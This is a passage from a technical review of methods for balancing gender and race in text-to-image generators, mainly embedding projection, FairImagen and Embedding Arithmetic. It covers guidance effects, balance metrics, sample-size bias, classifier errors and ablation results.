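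Whether the edited token vectors stay constant during generation depends on the model. In Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL, image patches attend to the token vectors without changing them. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, text and image vectors attend to each other, and both change from layer to layer. *Padding Tone* found that these two models store information in the padding vectors during generation, though those vectors contain little at the start. Without padding, FLUX often missed key details.

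This lets group information re-enter the text vectors after projection. Once the partly formed image shows a woman, joint attention can copy that information into the vectors for "nurse" or into the padding. Each denoising step starts again with the edited text vectors but keeps the image from the previous step.

### Guidance and the empty prompt

Classifier-free guidance compares a prediction for the prompt with one for an empty prompt, so a program could also project the empty prompt's embedding. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists separate inputs for the two prompts' embeddings in a Stable Diffusion 3 pipeline, each with a token-level and a pooled version. Its example for Stable Diffusion 3 uses an empty negative prompt, a guidance scale of 7 and 28 steps. Fu and colleagues use the same scale and number of steps, but neither they nor Chuang and colleagues say whether they project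 the empty prompt's embedding.

The choice could matter a lot, because guidance magnifies any difference between the two embeddings. If the network's prediction were a linear function of the embedding, guidance would have the same effect as using the embedding

$$c_\varnothing+w\,(c-c_\varnothing)$$

where $c$ is the prompt embedding, $c_\varnothing$ the embedding of the empty prompt and $w$ the guidance scale. In the running example, "CEO" has a gender coordinate of 2.6, and the midpoint between the groups is 2. Suppose the empty prompt has a coordinate of 1.5. The table shows the result for $w=7$.

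| Edit | "CEO" | Empty prompt | After guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 1.5 | 9.2 |
| Project "CEO" only | 0 | 1.5 | −9 |
| Project both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Project "CEO" only, restore the midpoint | 2 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Project both, restore the midpoint | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Projecting only "CEO" replaces a strong push towards men with an even stronger push towards women, because −9 is further than 9.2 from the midpoint, 2. Restoring the midpoint reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the two embeddings still differ. The coordinate ends up halfway between the group averages only if both embeddings are projected and the midpoint is restored. Real generators aren't linear, so they won't match these numbers, but a one-sided edit still creates a group difference that guidance can magnify.

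Users sometimes type a negative prompt to keep something out of the picture. A user who wants women might enter "man", for example, and projecting that prompt would weaken the instruction. A program could avoid this by projecting the empty prompt but not the negative prompts that users write.

The issue doesn't normally arise with FLUX.1-dev. Its developers trained it to imitate guided predictions, so it takes the guidance scale as an input and makes one prediction per step without an empty prompt.

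### Stable Diffusion 2.1

Chuang and colleagues say they apply their matrix to "the prompt embedding" of Stable Diffusion 2.1, but they don't specify whether this is the pooled or the token-level embedding. Lee and Kim explain that the prompt enters this generator only through cross-attention to 77 token vectors. The generator therefore has no pooled input, so the matrix can affect the images only by changing token vectors.

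Chuang and colleagues may still have fitted the matrix on summary vectors, because their formulas use one vector per prompt. They report an average distance of 0.54 between the male and female versions of an unseen occupation, which would mean a cosine similarity of about 0.85 if the vectors have length 1. That is close to the similarities they report between other CLIP prompts. In this model's encoder, summary and token vectors both have 1,024 numbers, so software could multiply either kind by the matrix without an error. But a direction that represents gender in the summary vector need not represent gender in the token vector for "nurse".

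Lee and Kim edit a single position instead, the word that names the person. Their method, DebFilter, adds an offset to that word's vector and works as follows:

1. Run the generator on a neutral prompt, such as "a person who works as a CEO", and on a version that names a gender.
2. Find the change to the word's vector that brings the neutral prompt's attention output as close as possible to the other prompt's output. This is a least-squares fit over 16 cross-attention layers.
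3. Average the change over the first two denoising steps, which largely determine the layout and main features of the image.
4. Average again over three occupations (CEO, firefighter and driver) and use the result for every new prompt.

To balance male-dominated occupations, Lee and Kim add the offset to half the images. In ten such occupations, 40% to 53% of the men in the original images became women, so the offset changed the gender in most of the images that received it. A change at one position can therefore outweigh the other 76 vectors. This doesn't show that deleting a component at one position would be enough, because Lee and Kim chose the offset to make up for the vectors they left unchanged.

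Editing one position also allows different changes for different people in the same picture. For "a doctor and a nurse", Lee and Kim added the offset at "doctor" and subtracted it at "nurse", which reversed the genders and kept the layout. This method requires identifying the token that names each person, which is unnecessary when a matrix is applied to every position.

### Editing only the pooled vector

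*Embedding Arithmetic*, by contrast, edits only the pooled CLIP vector in FLUX.1-dev and leaves the T5 token vectors unchanged. It argues that the T5 vectors control fine-grained language structure, while the pooled vector represents global attributes, including demographics. Because it treats occupational stereotypes as global associations, it concludes that editing the pooled vector is enough. Editing one vector also takes less computation than editing hundreds, though both take little.

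The method adds a group vector instead of projecting one out. For each group, it takes the embedding of an occupation prompt that names the group, subtracts the embedding of the same prompt without the group, and averages the differences over ten occupations. A look-up table stores 14 of these vectors: two for gender, four for race and eight for combinations of the two. For each image, the program picks a vector and adds it with a chosen strength.

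In tests on two occupations outside those ten, changing the pooled vector while leaving the T5 vectors untouched was enough to switch the gender that FLUX drew for a neutral prompt. As the strength increased, images of carpenters switched from male to female at about 0.75, and images of nurses switched from female to male at about 1.5. The images still showed the right occupation at these strengths, but became much less recognisable above 3.

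This supports the claim that adding a group vector to the pooled embedding is enough, but not the claim that removing one is enough. A projected pooled vector doesn't steer the image towards men, and the T5 vectors still describe a nurse, whom FLUX draws as a woman by default. *Embedding Arithmetic* reports a trial of Chuang and colleagues' matrix on FLUX. All the nurses stayed the same gender, but the mechanics became fairly mixed.

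The 14 stored vectors would also be a poor choice for projection. The male and female vectors have positive cosine similarity, which *Embedding Arithmetic* attributes to shared content, such as the presence of a person. Projecting out both vectors would remove that content, as projecting out raw group averages does.

The pooled vector affects the whole image, so the method can make everyone in "a team of doctors" look alike and can't assign different genders to two people in one scene. *Embedding Arithmetic* acknowledges both limits and suggests combining the pooled edit with control over where attention falls.

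### Other text encoders

Fu and colleagues tested two variants of FairImagen, one with T5 and one with OpenCLIP, an openly developed version of CLIP. The table gives their balance scores, where 1 means every group appears equally often and 0 means only one group appears.

| Score | Standard | T5 | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, targeted alone | 0.560 | 0.572 | 0.573 |
| Race, targeted alone | 0.389 | 0.386 | 0.387 |
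| Age, targeted alone | 0.412 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Gender, targeted together with race | 0.537 | 0.480 | 0.482 |
| Race, targeted together with gender | 0.320 | 0.310 | 0.311 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that the method works with different encoders. For gender alone, the differences are smaller than the standard deviation across ten random seeds, which was about 0.02. But the T5 and OpenCLIP scores never differ by more than 0.002, which is surprising because the two encoders have such different designs and training.

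It is also unclear what the variants change. Fu and colleagues say that the variants replace the CLIP encoder, but a trained generator can't simply accept vectors from a new encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 already uses CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5 together, so the variants may differ only in which encoder's vectors they edit. If a step that all the variants share, such as adding noise, produces most of the effect, the variants would score similarly whichever encoder they used. The results are therefore only weak evidence that projection itself works equally well with every encoder.

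Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, and FLUX.1 all use a pooled vector. Newer image models often replace CLIP and T5 with a large language model. Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, both released in 2025, use language models that can also process images, and they pass only token vectors to the generator. The companies behind closed models such as GPT Image and Gemini don't publish enough detail to tell whether those models use a pooled vector.

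As described, FairImagen's noise step and the pooled edit in *Embedding Arithmetic* both require a pooled vector. Without one, they would have to act on token vectors, where the group signal can differ by position. Most large language models use a causal mask, as CLIP does, so information about a group word would appear only at that word and after it.

Padding can matter more with a language model. *Padding Tone* tested a generator that uses the language model LLaMA, adapted for image generation. Images made from the padding alone were much closer to the normal images (a distance of 0.48) than images made from the words alone (7.37). Most of the information was in the padding nearest the words. The first fifth of the padding produced images with a prompt-match score of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

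A projection applied only to the word tokens would miss most of the information that generator uses. *Padding Tone* links this pattern to training the encoder together with the generator, since the padding carried little information in the models with unchanged encoders. Anyone adapting projection to a new model should therefore first test which positions affect the image, for example by swapping the vectors at each position between a male and a female prompt.

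## How is the balance of generated images measured?

To test whether a projection works, researchers generate images from neutral prompts, label the apparent gender or race of the people in them, and compare each group's share with a target. Studies differ in their formula, classifier and number of images per prompt, and any of these can change the score. Scores from different papers are therefore rarely directly comparable.

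### Four measures of balance

If a model draws 9 men and 3 women for "a photo of a CEO", their shares are $p_1=0.75$ and $p_2=0.25$. An even split among $k$ groups would give each a share of $1/k$.

Chuang and colleagues use the discrepancy, which is the straight-line distance between the observed shares and an even split:

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \left(p_i-\tfrac1k\right)^2}$$

The discrepancy for the CEO images is 0.35. An even split gives 0, and the largest possible value is $\sqrt{1-1/k}$, or 0.71 for two groups and 0.89 for five. Discrepancies for gender and race are therefore on different scales.

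Fu and colleagues add up the absolute deviations and rescale them, so that 1 means an even split and 0 means that only one group appears:

$$1-\frac{\sum_i|p_i-1/k|}{2(1-1/k)}$$

The deviations in the example add up to 0.5 and the denominator is 1, so the score is 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues report the majority share, which they call skew. Here it is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

*Embedding Arithmetic* uses Shannon entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the group of a randomly chosen image:

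$$-\sum_i p_i\log_k p_i$$

It also runs from 0 for a single group to 1 for an even split, and the CEO images score 0.81.

| Men and women | Discrepancy | FairImagen score | Majority share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.81 |
| 11 and 1 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 92% | 0.41 |
| 12 and 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

For two groups, the first three measures convert into one another exactly. If the majority share is $m$, the discrepancy is $\sqrt2\,(m-\frac12)$ and the FairImagen score is $2(1-m)$. Entropy gives imbalanced sets a higher score than FairImagen does, because it rises steeply as soon as a few members of the minority appear. A model that draws three men for every woman gets 0.81 on entropy and 0.50 on the FairImagen score, where 1 is perfect balance on both.

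None of the four measures records which group is in the majority, so 9 women and 3 men score the same as 9 men and 3 women. If a study pooled its images across occupations before scoring them, male CEOs would cancel out female nurses, and a model that followed every stereotype could look balanced. Scoring each occupation separately and then averaging avoids this, but each occupation's score then depends on few images.

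### What small samples do to the scores

A generator that draws men and women with equal probability produces exactly five of each in only 25% of batches of ten. Every other batch has a majority of one gender or the other, and both count as skew. For an even number of images $n$, the expected majority share is

$$\frac12+\frac12\binom{n}{n/2}2^{-n}$$

With ten images this comes to 62%, not 50%. The table gives the average result for such a generator under each measure.

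| Images per prompt | Majority share | Discrepancy | FairImagen score | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 61% | 0.16 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 58% | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 54% | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

The 62% applies to Zhao and colleagues, who generate ten images for each of 83 occupations, compute the majority share for each occupation and average the results. They report 83.25% for the unmodified Stable Diffusion XL, which corresponds to 691 of 830 images and is consistent with a single batch of ten per occupation. Perfectly fair sampling would lower this figure by about 21 points, to 62%, rather than by 33 points, to 50%. Ten images also make it hard to tell a fair generator from a slightly skewed one, since a generator that draws 60% men has an expected majority share of 65%, compared with 62% for a fair one.

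Fu and colleagues generate 12 images per prompt but don't say whether they average scores over prompts or pool the images first. Averaging is more likely. Their unmodified Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.167 for gender, which under pooling would mean that 92% of the people drawn were of one gender. That seems unlikely, because their occupations include female-stereotyped ones such as nurse and librarian, and Gupta and Brown's audit found only 70% men in images from the same model family. With averaging, a generator that drew men and women with equal probability would score about 0.77.

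For race, the corresponding expected score is about 0.70. Fu and colleagues count five racial groups, and 12 people can't be split evenly among them, so the best possible batch scores 0.875. For gender, a method that deliberately put six men and six women in every batch would score 1, so a quota scores higher on average than fair random sampling.

Sample size matters less for the other two studies. Chuang and colleagues label 100 images per profession by machine and 25 by hand. They report a standard deviation alongside each average discrepancy, which suggests that they score professions separately. If so, a fair generator would have an average gender discrepancy of 0.06 with 100 images and 0.11 with 25, and about 0.08 and 0.17 for their five race groups. *Embedding Arithmetic* scores 100 images per profession, and a fair generator's expected entropy at that sample size is already 0.99.

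Researchers could correct for the problem by simulating a fair generator with the same number of images and reporting its score beside their own. For two groups, where $\hat p$ is the observed share of women among $n$ images, they could also subtract $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(n-1)$ from $(\hat p-\frac12)^2$ to get a statistically unbiased estimate of the true share's squared deviation from one half.

### Errors in the labels

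Most studies use an automatic classifier to label the people in generated images as men or women. Fu and colleagues use DeepFace, and Chuang and colleagues use CLIP. Zhao and colleagues ask BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, whether the person looks male or female.

Researchers disagree about whether to use FairFace, a classifier trained on the FairFace dataset of face photographs. Chuang and colleagues rejected it because generated images differ too much from its training photographs. They say this significantly impairs its performance, but they give no figures. *Embedding Arithmetic* chose it after comparing three classifiers on portraits that FLUX generated from prompts naming one of two genders and one of six races, with 100 for each combination.

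| Classifier | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace | 95.7% | 88.4% |
| FairFace | 100% | 92.8% |
| CLIP | 100% | 84.8% |

Both findings could be right. Chuang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model, while *Embedding Arithmetic* used newer portraits and cropped them to the face before classifying them. The FLUX test is also easy because its prompts name a group, which may lead the model to draw that group's features conspicuously. The labels may be less accurate for people drawn from neutral prompts. Even in this test, FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces as Indian, so *Embedding Arithmetic* dropped the Hispanic and Middle Eastern groups from its experiments.

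Even a small classifier error rate can distort the measured balance when a model's images are very skewed. If a classifier mislabels 5% of men as women, a set of images showing only men gets a FairImagen score of 0.10 instead of 0, and an entropy of 0.29 instead of 0. If the same error rate $e$ applies to both genders, one can recover the true share of women from the observed share $\hat p$ as $(\hat p-e)/(1-2e)$.

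The errors appear to be larger for race. When human annotators replaced CLIP in Chuang and colleagues' study, the race discrepancy of the unmodified model rose from 0.53 to 0.72. The human test used fewer images, but that would explain only about 0.02 of the increase. The rest most likely arose because CLIP assigned similar-looking people to different races, which made the images seem more diverse than they were. The gender discrepancy rose less, from 0.41 with CLIP to 0.47 with human labels.

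The edit could also cause labelling errors. Fu and colleagues warn that removing the group signal can produce overly neutral people, such as a man who looks feminine. A classifier with only "male" and "female" labels may label some of these faces male and others female, which would raise the balance score even if viewers saw no more women than before. Having people label the images, with an "unclear" option, would reveal this problem.

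### Which shares count as balanced?

All four measures treat equal shares as the ideal. In a survey of research on fairness in image generation, Smith and colleagues found that most papers adopt such a target without defending it. *Embedding Arithmetic* does defend it, on the grounds that choosing a separate target for each profession would be subjective and difficult.

The main alternative to equal shares is to match the real workforce. Whether an edit counts as an improvement can depend on which target is used. In Gupta and Brown's nurse images, for example, men were a minority but far more common than among real US nurses. Raising their share to 50% would meet the equal-shares target but move the images further from the real workforce.

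A workforce target gives viewers an accurate picture of who does a job, but it requires choosing a country and a year, and it reproduces any exclusion that shaped that workforce. An equal target avoids these problems, which may matter because, as Smith and colleagues note, user studies show that images can change people's beliefs about how common a group is. For race, however, an equal target depends on how many groups the researcher lists. The target share for White people is 25% with four groups and 20% with five, and no fact about the world determines how many groups to use.

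Researchers can also measure whether the model draws every group equally well, without setting a target for the shares. Smith and colleagues treat this as a separate notion of fairness because a model can reach an even split and still serve one group badly. They don't endorse a single target, but they ask researchers to justify the one they choose. They also ask anyone claiming to have achieved fairness to allow for uncertainty and to state in advance how large a deviation they would accept.

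One can adapt the discrepancy to any target by replacing $1/k$ with the desired share of each group. Entropy is harder to adapt because it is always highest for an even split.

The categories are crude. The four projection and steering studies above count only men and women, so their gender scores don't measure the representation of non-binary people. *Embedding Arithmetic* attributes this limitation to a lack of datasets and classifiers, and Chuang and colleagues attribute it to the conventions of existing benchmarks. The race categories also differ between studies. Chuang and colleagues include Indian people but not Middle Eastern people, Fu and colleagues do the reverse, and neither study has a category for people of mixed background. The labels can only describe how a generated person looks, because that person has no identity to check them against.

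### Fidelity and quality

A model could achieve perfect balance by ignoring the word "nurse" and drawing random people, so studies also measure whether the images still fit the prompt. CLIPScore measures this using the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the image. Fu and colleagues multiply the similarity by 2.5, so 0.31 becomes 0.78, and call the result accuracy.

CLIPScore has two weaknesses here. CLIP often encodes the prompt for the generator, so the same model helps to make the image and to score it. CLIP also reflects stereotypes. If it places "nurse" closer to pictures of women, an accurate picture of a male nurse will score lower than an equally accurate one of a woman, and a more balanced set of images will appear less faithful to the prompt.

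*Embedding Arithmetic* introduces the Concept Coherence Score to avoid using CLIP to evaluate itself. The score is the average probability that three visual question-answering models give to "yes" when asked whether the person in an image is, for example, a carpenter. In a validation test with three sets of 30 images, real and generated carpenters both scored high. The third set contained unrelated images, so the test doesn't show whether the score can detect when a carpenter becomes slightly less recognisable. The score also measures only whether the image matches the profession, not the rest of the prompt.

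MUSIQ, a neural network trained on human ratings, predicts how good a picture looks without using the prompt. Another common measure, FID, compares generated images with a set of real ones. If the real set is skewed, a model can score worse for being balanced. Kim and colleagues avoid this in an experiment on faces by adjusting the real set to match the target shares.

For prompts that name a gender, Zhao and colleagues report the mismatch rate, the share of images showing the wrong one. Their composite version also penalises a gap between male and female prompts:

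$$\sqrt{M^2+(M_f-M_m)^2}$$

Here $M$ is the overall rate, and $M_f$ and $M_m$ are the rates for female and male prompts. If 6% of female prompts and 2% of male prompts fail, the overall rate is 4% and the composite is 5.7%.

Fu and colleagues take the simple average of balance, CLIPScore and MUSIQ, and also use it to tune every method. In their gender experiment, balance ranges from 0.17 to 0.73 across methods, while CLIPScore, which measures fidelity to the prompt, ranges only from 0.76 to 0.81. The average therefore mostly reflects balance, and a method's CLIPScore can fall across much of that range with little effect on its rank.

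### Balance across guidance scales

A balance score applies only to the guidance scale used to generate the images. Kim and colleagues measured the share of women for 33 occupations at five scales per model. For the unmodified FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share averaged 15.9 percentage points. They also tested two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with weights edited by other researchers' methods to reduce bias at a scale of 7.5. Between scales of 2.5 and 12.5, the share of women still varied by 13.2 points in one version and 19.3 in the other.

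Some of that variation is due to chance. If each image had a 50% chance of showing a woman, the highest and lowest shares of women in five independent samples of 100 images would differ by about 12 percentage points. Reusing the same starting noise at every guidance scale would reduce this difference, but an average range of a few points can't by itself show that guidance changed the balance.

The direction of the changes is better evidence. Kim and colleagues compared low and high guidance for 25 occupations, using four prompt wordings for each. On FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the share of men in 96.2% of cases for male-dominated occupations, but increased the share of women in only 39.6% of cases for female-dominated ones. On Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were 75.0% and 70.8%.

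Kim and colleagues trace this asymmetry to the empty prompt, for which both models tend to draw women. Guidance pushes the image away from the empty prompt's prediction, and therefore towards men. Stronger guidance reduced the share of women in an occupation's images unless that share was already about 61% on Stable Diffusion 3, or 63% on FLUX.2. When they moved the empty prompt's embedding towards "male", these thresholds fell to 52% and 50%. This supports the concern that projecting only the user's prompt could leave a group difference for guidance to magnify.

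Rahman and colleagues set a tolerance for their audit of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three prompts: the average "masculine" score from CLIP could differ from 0.5 by at most 0.10 at any guidance scale. The largest gap was between 0.37 and 0.47 for a lawyer and between 0.41 and 0.51 for a librarian, so both prompts failed. For a scientist it was between 0.07 and 0.17, so the result was inconclusive.

Those intervals required 1,000 samples per scale. With 100, the margin of error would have been about 0.16, so even a perfectly balanced result could not have confirmed a gap below 0.10. To save time, Rahman and colleagues drew the samples from a small model trained to predict CLIP's scores, and the intervals don't include that model's own errors. An average score near 0.5 could also mean either an even mix of men and women or a series of faces that CLIP couldn't classify, a difference that counting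 people would reveal. The scientist prompt asks for goggles, which may make faces harder to classify.

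## Does removing the group signal balance the images?

Removing the group signal from a prompt embedding can still leave the images skewed. Projection is meant to keep the generator from favouring any group, but the generator must still depict someone, and whom it depicts from a neutral embedding depends on what it learned in training.

### Invariance and balance

Let $s(c)$ be the share of women among the images that a generator produces from the embedding $c$. Projection is meant to make the embedding invariant, so that it stays the same whichever group the prompt names. "Male nurse" and "female nurse" then give the same $s$, but that value need not be $\frac12$, which is what balance between two groups requires. For example, a generator that drew a woman for every prompt would give $s=1$ for both.

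Balance doesn't require invariance either. A program could add "male" to half of all prompts and "female" to the other half. Every embedding would then contain a strong gender signal, but the images would split evenly.

Zhao and colleagues found nearly invariant but unbalanced results when they tested DeAR, an older method that learns a correction to hide the group. With DeAR applied to Stable Diffusion XL, almost everyone in the images had the same gender, whichever gender the prompt named. Their error rates imply that the images showed the wrong gender 89% of the time when the prompt named one gender, and never when it named the other. On neutral prompts, 99.88% of the images showed the majority gender.

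Even a generator trained from scratch on projected embeddings could reproduce the skew of its training pictures. Suppose the projection maps "nurse", "male nurse" and "female nurse" to one vector, and 80% of the pictures with those captions show women. If the generator learned this data perfectly, 80% of the pictures it generated from that vector would show women.

*LightFair* includes a theorem that seems to avoid this problem. Under its assumptions, a neutral prompt produces every group equally often exactly when its embedding is equally far from the points that represent each group in that occupation. This can hold only if the generator has no preference of its own at equal distances. A simple invented model shows what happens if it does have one:

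$$\log\frac{s}{1-s}=\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\frac{d_m^2-d_f^2}{2}$$

Here $d_m$ and $d_f$ are the embedding's distances from the male and female averages, and $\pi$ is the share of generated images that show women when those distances are equal. In the running example, the male and female averages have gender coordinates of 3 and 1, and "nurse" has 1.4. If $\pi$ is 80% for nurses, the unedited prompt produces 93% women. Projecting out the gender direction and adding back the midpoint, 2, makes the last term zero, but 80% of the nurses are still women.

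An even split would require a coordinate of about 2.7 for "nurse" and about 1.3 for "CEO", where 20% of the images show women by default, so no single neutral value balances both occupations.

*LightFair* also argues that the generator shows little bias when the text embedding has none, and its example is prompts that name a group. But those prompts contain a strong group signal, so they show that the generator follows instructions about gender, not that it draws an even mix of genders when the prompt doesn't specify one.

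### What removal achieves on its own

When Zhao and colleagues used SPD to remove five directions, the average majority share on neutral prompts fell from 83.25% to 78.66% in Stable Diffusion XL and from 84.94% to 81.20% in CoDi. Perfectly fair sampling would average about 62% with ten images, so SPD closed roughly a fifth of the gap in the first model and a sixth in the second. Each figure would typically vary by about one percentage point by chance, so the improvement is probably real but small.

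SPD probably didn't remove all gender information from the embeddings, so this small effect doesn't show what a generator draws without it. If SPD had removed it all, prompts for men and prompts for women would give the same share of women, $s$. The error rate would be $s$ on prompts for men and $1-s$ on prompts for women, which averages 50% whatever $s$ is. In Stable Diffusion XL, the overall error rate was 0.78% with SPD and 2.35% without it. The edited embeddings therefore still contained enough gender information for the generator to follow the prompt almost every time.

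Chuang and colleagues want to balance the images rather than eliminate the group signal, so they only shrink the group component when generating images. They note that the ideal embedding may not lie midway between the male and female versions of a prompt. Their images improved much less than their embeddings did. The table shows their results for the 20 occupations they did not use to fit the matrix.

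| | Distance between group embeddings | Image discrepancy, CLIP labels | Image discrepancy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.54 to 0.16 (−70%) | 0.412 to 0.354 (−14%) | 0.472 to 0.372 (−21%) |
| Race | 0.69 to 0.26 (−62%) | 0.528 to 0.455 (−14%) | 0.723 to 0.589 (−19%) |

Based on the human labels, the average majority share for gender fell from 83% to 76%. The large remaining skew could come from the generator's defaults. It could also come from the group signal that the calibration left behind, since a trained network may respond strongly even to a small difference.

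*Embedding Arithmetic* tried a version of this matrix on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Its entropy scores imply that the less common gender rose from about 1% to 15% of firefighters and from 0% to 7% of mechanics, but only from 0% to 3% of nurses and flight attendants. The paper adapted the matrix to steer images towards chosen groups, so these results don't show the effect of removal alone.

Fu and colleagues compared FairImagen with two methods that remove group directions and add nothing random. On their gender score, where 1 is an even split, unmodified Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.167. SAL, which removes directions that covary with the group labels, scored 0.217. The PCA method based on gendered words scored 0.350. FairImagen reached 0.560, but it also adds a group component after the projection.

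### How FairImagen adds a group back

The added component is FairImagen's empirical noise, $\epsilon\,\delta\,\nu_g$: a group vector $\nu_g$ multiplied by a size $\delta$ sampled from real prompts and by the strength $\epsilon$. It does two jobs at once. With two groups of equal size, the male vector $\nu$ and the female vector $-\nu$ point in opposite directions. If $\bar E$ is the overall average, then at $\epsilon=1$ the noise adds, on average,

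$$(\nu\cdot\bar E)\,\nu\;\pm\;\|\nu\|^2\,\nu$$

with a plus sign for men and a minus sign for women. The part before the $\pm$ is the same for every image. If $\nu$ has length 1, it restores the midpoint that the projection removed. The part after the $\pm$ moves the embedding towards the chosen group. In the running example, the sum is 2 + 1 for men and 2 − 1 for women.

Fu and colleagues add noise partly to keep the people in the images from looking too neutral. In their example, the same prompt produces a bearded firefighter with added noise and a clean-shaven one without it. Both are men, so the example shows a change in appearance rather than in gender balance.

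Their ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time, tests several kinds of noise for gender.

| Variant | What the program adds after projection | Gender score |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical noise | A group component with a sampled size | 0.455 |
| Mean empirical noise | A group component with the average size | 0.432 |
| Fixed directional noise | +1 or −1 along the group direction | 0.258 |
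| Fixed directional noise, $b=1$ | The same, apparently with one sign favoured | 0.197 |
| Constant shift | The same group shift for every image | 0.242 |
| Random noise | Gaussian noise unrelated to the groups | 0.167 |
| Fixed random noise | One Gaussian vector, reused each time | 0.258 |
| Projection bypassed | No projection; possibly no noise | 0.136 |

The test was probably small. Seven of the eight scores are multiples of 1/66, as they would be with 11 prompts and 12 images per prompt. If so, the less common gender for each prompt accounted for 30 of 132 images with empirical noise, 17 with fixed directional noise, 11 with random noise and 9 with the projection bypassed. Chance could easily explain the difference of six images between fixed directional and random noise, but it is unlikely to explain the difference of 19 between empirical and random noise.

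The table has no row for projection with no added noise. Fu and colleagues did run this condition when they varied $\epsilon$ from 0 (no noise) to 1, but they plot the results without giving the score at zero. They report only that more noise improved balance, with a modest loss of image quality and fidelity to the prompt.

The closest substitutes in the table, random noise and the constant shift, keep the projection but don't choose a random group for each image. They scored 0.167 and 0.242, compared with 0.432 for a random group component of average size. This suggests that choosing a group at random matters a lot. The comparison is imperfect because the paper doesn't give the size of the constant shift, and random noise could have effects of its own.

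Step size also appears to matter. Fixed directional noise also moves embeddings in both directions along the group axis, but it scored only 0.258, possibly because a step of 1 was too small to change the gender of most images.

It is unclear whether the row with the projection bypassed includes noise. Fu and colleagues say that it "uses the original prompt embedding", which suggests that it has no noise and just measures the unmodified model. Its CLIPScore of 0.817 fits this reading, because the unmodified model scored 0.819 in another of their ablations. But they also say that the row separates the effect of projection from that of noise, which suggests that the noise stayed on.

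Even if it did, the low score wouldn't show that a random group component fails without projection. Empirical noise includes the midpoint component, which an unprojected embedding already has. In the running example, adding 3 or 1 to the original "CEO" coordinate of 2.6 gives 5.6 or 3.6. Both exceed the male average of 3, so the noise would push every image towards men. A fair test would add only the random part of the noise.

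When Fu and colleagues varied the group component from −5 to 15 for a firefighter prompt, the images switched from mostly men to mostly women slightly above zero. This could be because there were more male than female training prompts, which put zero in the wrong place, or because the generator draws firefighters as men by default. Running the same test on nurses would help separate these explanations. The nurse images should also switch at a positive value if zero is misplaced, but at a negative value if the generator's defaults are responsible, because an embedding at zero would then produce mostly women.

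### Adding a group without removing anything

*Embedding Arithmetic* adds a randomly chosen group vector without removing the original group signal. In its strength test, images of nurses switched gender at a strength of 1.5, compared with 0.75 for carpenters. The occupation became much less recognisable only above 3, so the usable range is fairly wide, but the strength needed to switch gender varies by occupation.

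The main experiment used a strength of 1.25 for every occupation. For nurses in FLUX, the entropy score was 0.95 (about 37% men) with vectors for gender alone and 0.68 (about 18% men) with vectors that combine gender and race. If half the vectors in the second test were male, only about a third of the male ones produced a man. Drawing vectors at random doesn't guarantee balance if the added component is too weak to overcome the generator's default.

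The vectors must also work for occupations they weren't taken from. In tests of 200 images each, a gender vector taken from "mechanic" alone left 96% of the carpenters male, and with one taken from "childcare worker", 85% of the flight attendants were still of the original majority gender. Vectors averaged over two or four varied occupations gave a roughly even split. *Embedding Arithmetic* averages over ten because the images then showed the occupation more consistently.

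Other recent methods also choose a group for each image, but change attention inside the generator instead of the prompt embedding. Park et al. (2025), in *Fair Generation Without Unfair Distortions*, sample a target group with equal probability and adjust selected attention layers to include it. Much like FairImagen, *EquiSteer* (2026) removes the existing group signal and then adds a target group, but it does this in the attention layers that connect text to image. Across four image models, it reduced the average gap between groups by up to 87%.

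### Which step balances the images?

The evidence suggests that FairImagen's balance comes mainly from the random group component. Methods that only remove a signal left most of the skew, although some didn't fully remove the signal. *Embedding Arithmetic* produced nearly even group splits for several occupations without removing anything. But these studies used different models, prompts and measures, so they can't show how much each step contributes to FairImagen's result.

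Projection could still help by reducing how strong the random component needs to be. The table below applies the invented model to images of nurses, 80% of which show women by default. Half the images get a shift towards men, and the other half get an equal shift towards women.

| Size of the random shift | Women, without projection | Women, with projection and midpoint restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 80% |
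| 1 | 82% | 66% |
| 2 | 60% | 53% |

In this model, projection helps at every strength, but a large enough random shift brings the share of women close to half even without projection. A large shift makes nearly every image show the group the program chose, so the generator's default hardly matters. A smaller shift is still preferable, since a large one can make the occupation harder to recognise.

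Testing the same four combinations (no edit, projection alone, random groups alone, and both together) on real generators would show whether they behave this way. Each condition should use the same prompts and starting noise, and the random part should have its midpoint component removed. Researchers would also need to test several strengths, because a random part that looks ineffective at one strength might work at a slightly higher one.

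The conditions with random groups would allow another check without extra runs. The program could record which group it chose for each image, and researchers could compare that choice with the person in the picture. If the two nearly always matched, the program's random choice would be producing the balance. If they often differed but the images still split evenly, the generator would be producing an even mix on its own from the edited embedding.

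## How does projection compare with other ways of balancing images?

Results for projection vary widely between studies, even when the method is nominally the same. Many of the methods that balance images better than projection assign a group to each image and add that group to the prompt, the embedding or the generator's internal values.

### The calibrated projection on Stable Diffusion 2.1

The matrix that Chuang and colleagues fitted on 80 occupations made images of 20 other occupations only modestly more balanced. By CLIP's labels, the gender discrepancy (0 for an even split) fell from 0.412 to 0.354, which means the majority gender's average share fell from 79% to 75%. The race discrepancy fell by the same proportion, and both reductions were slightly larger by human labels. Chuang and colleagues used the same random seeds with and without the matrix.

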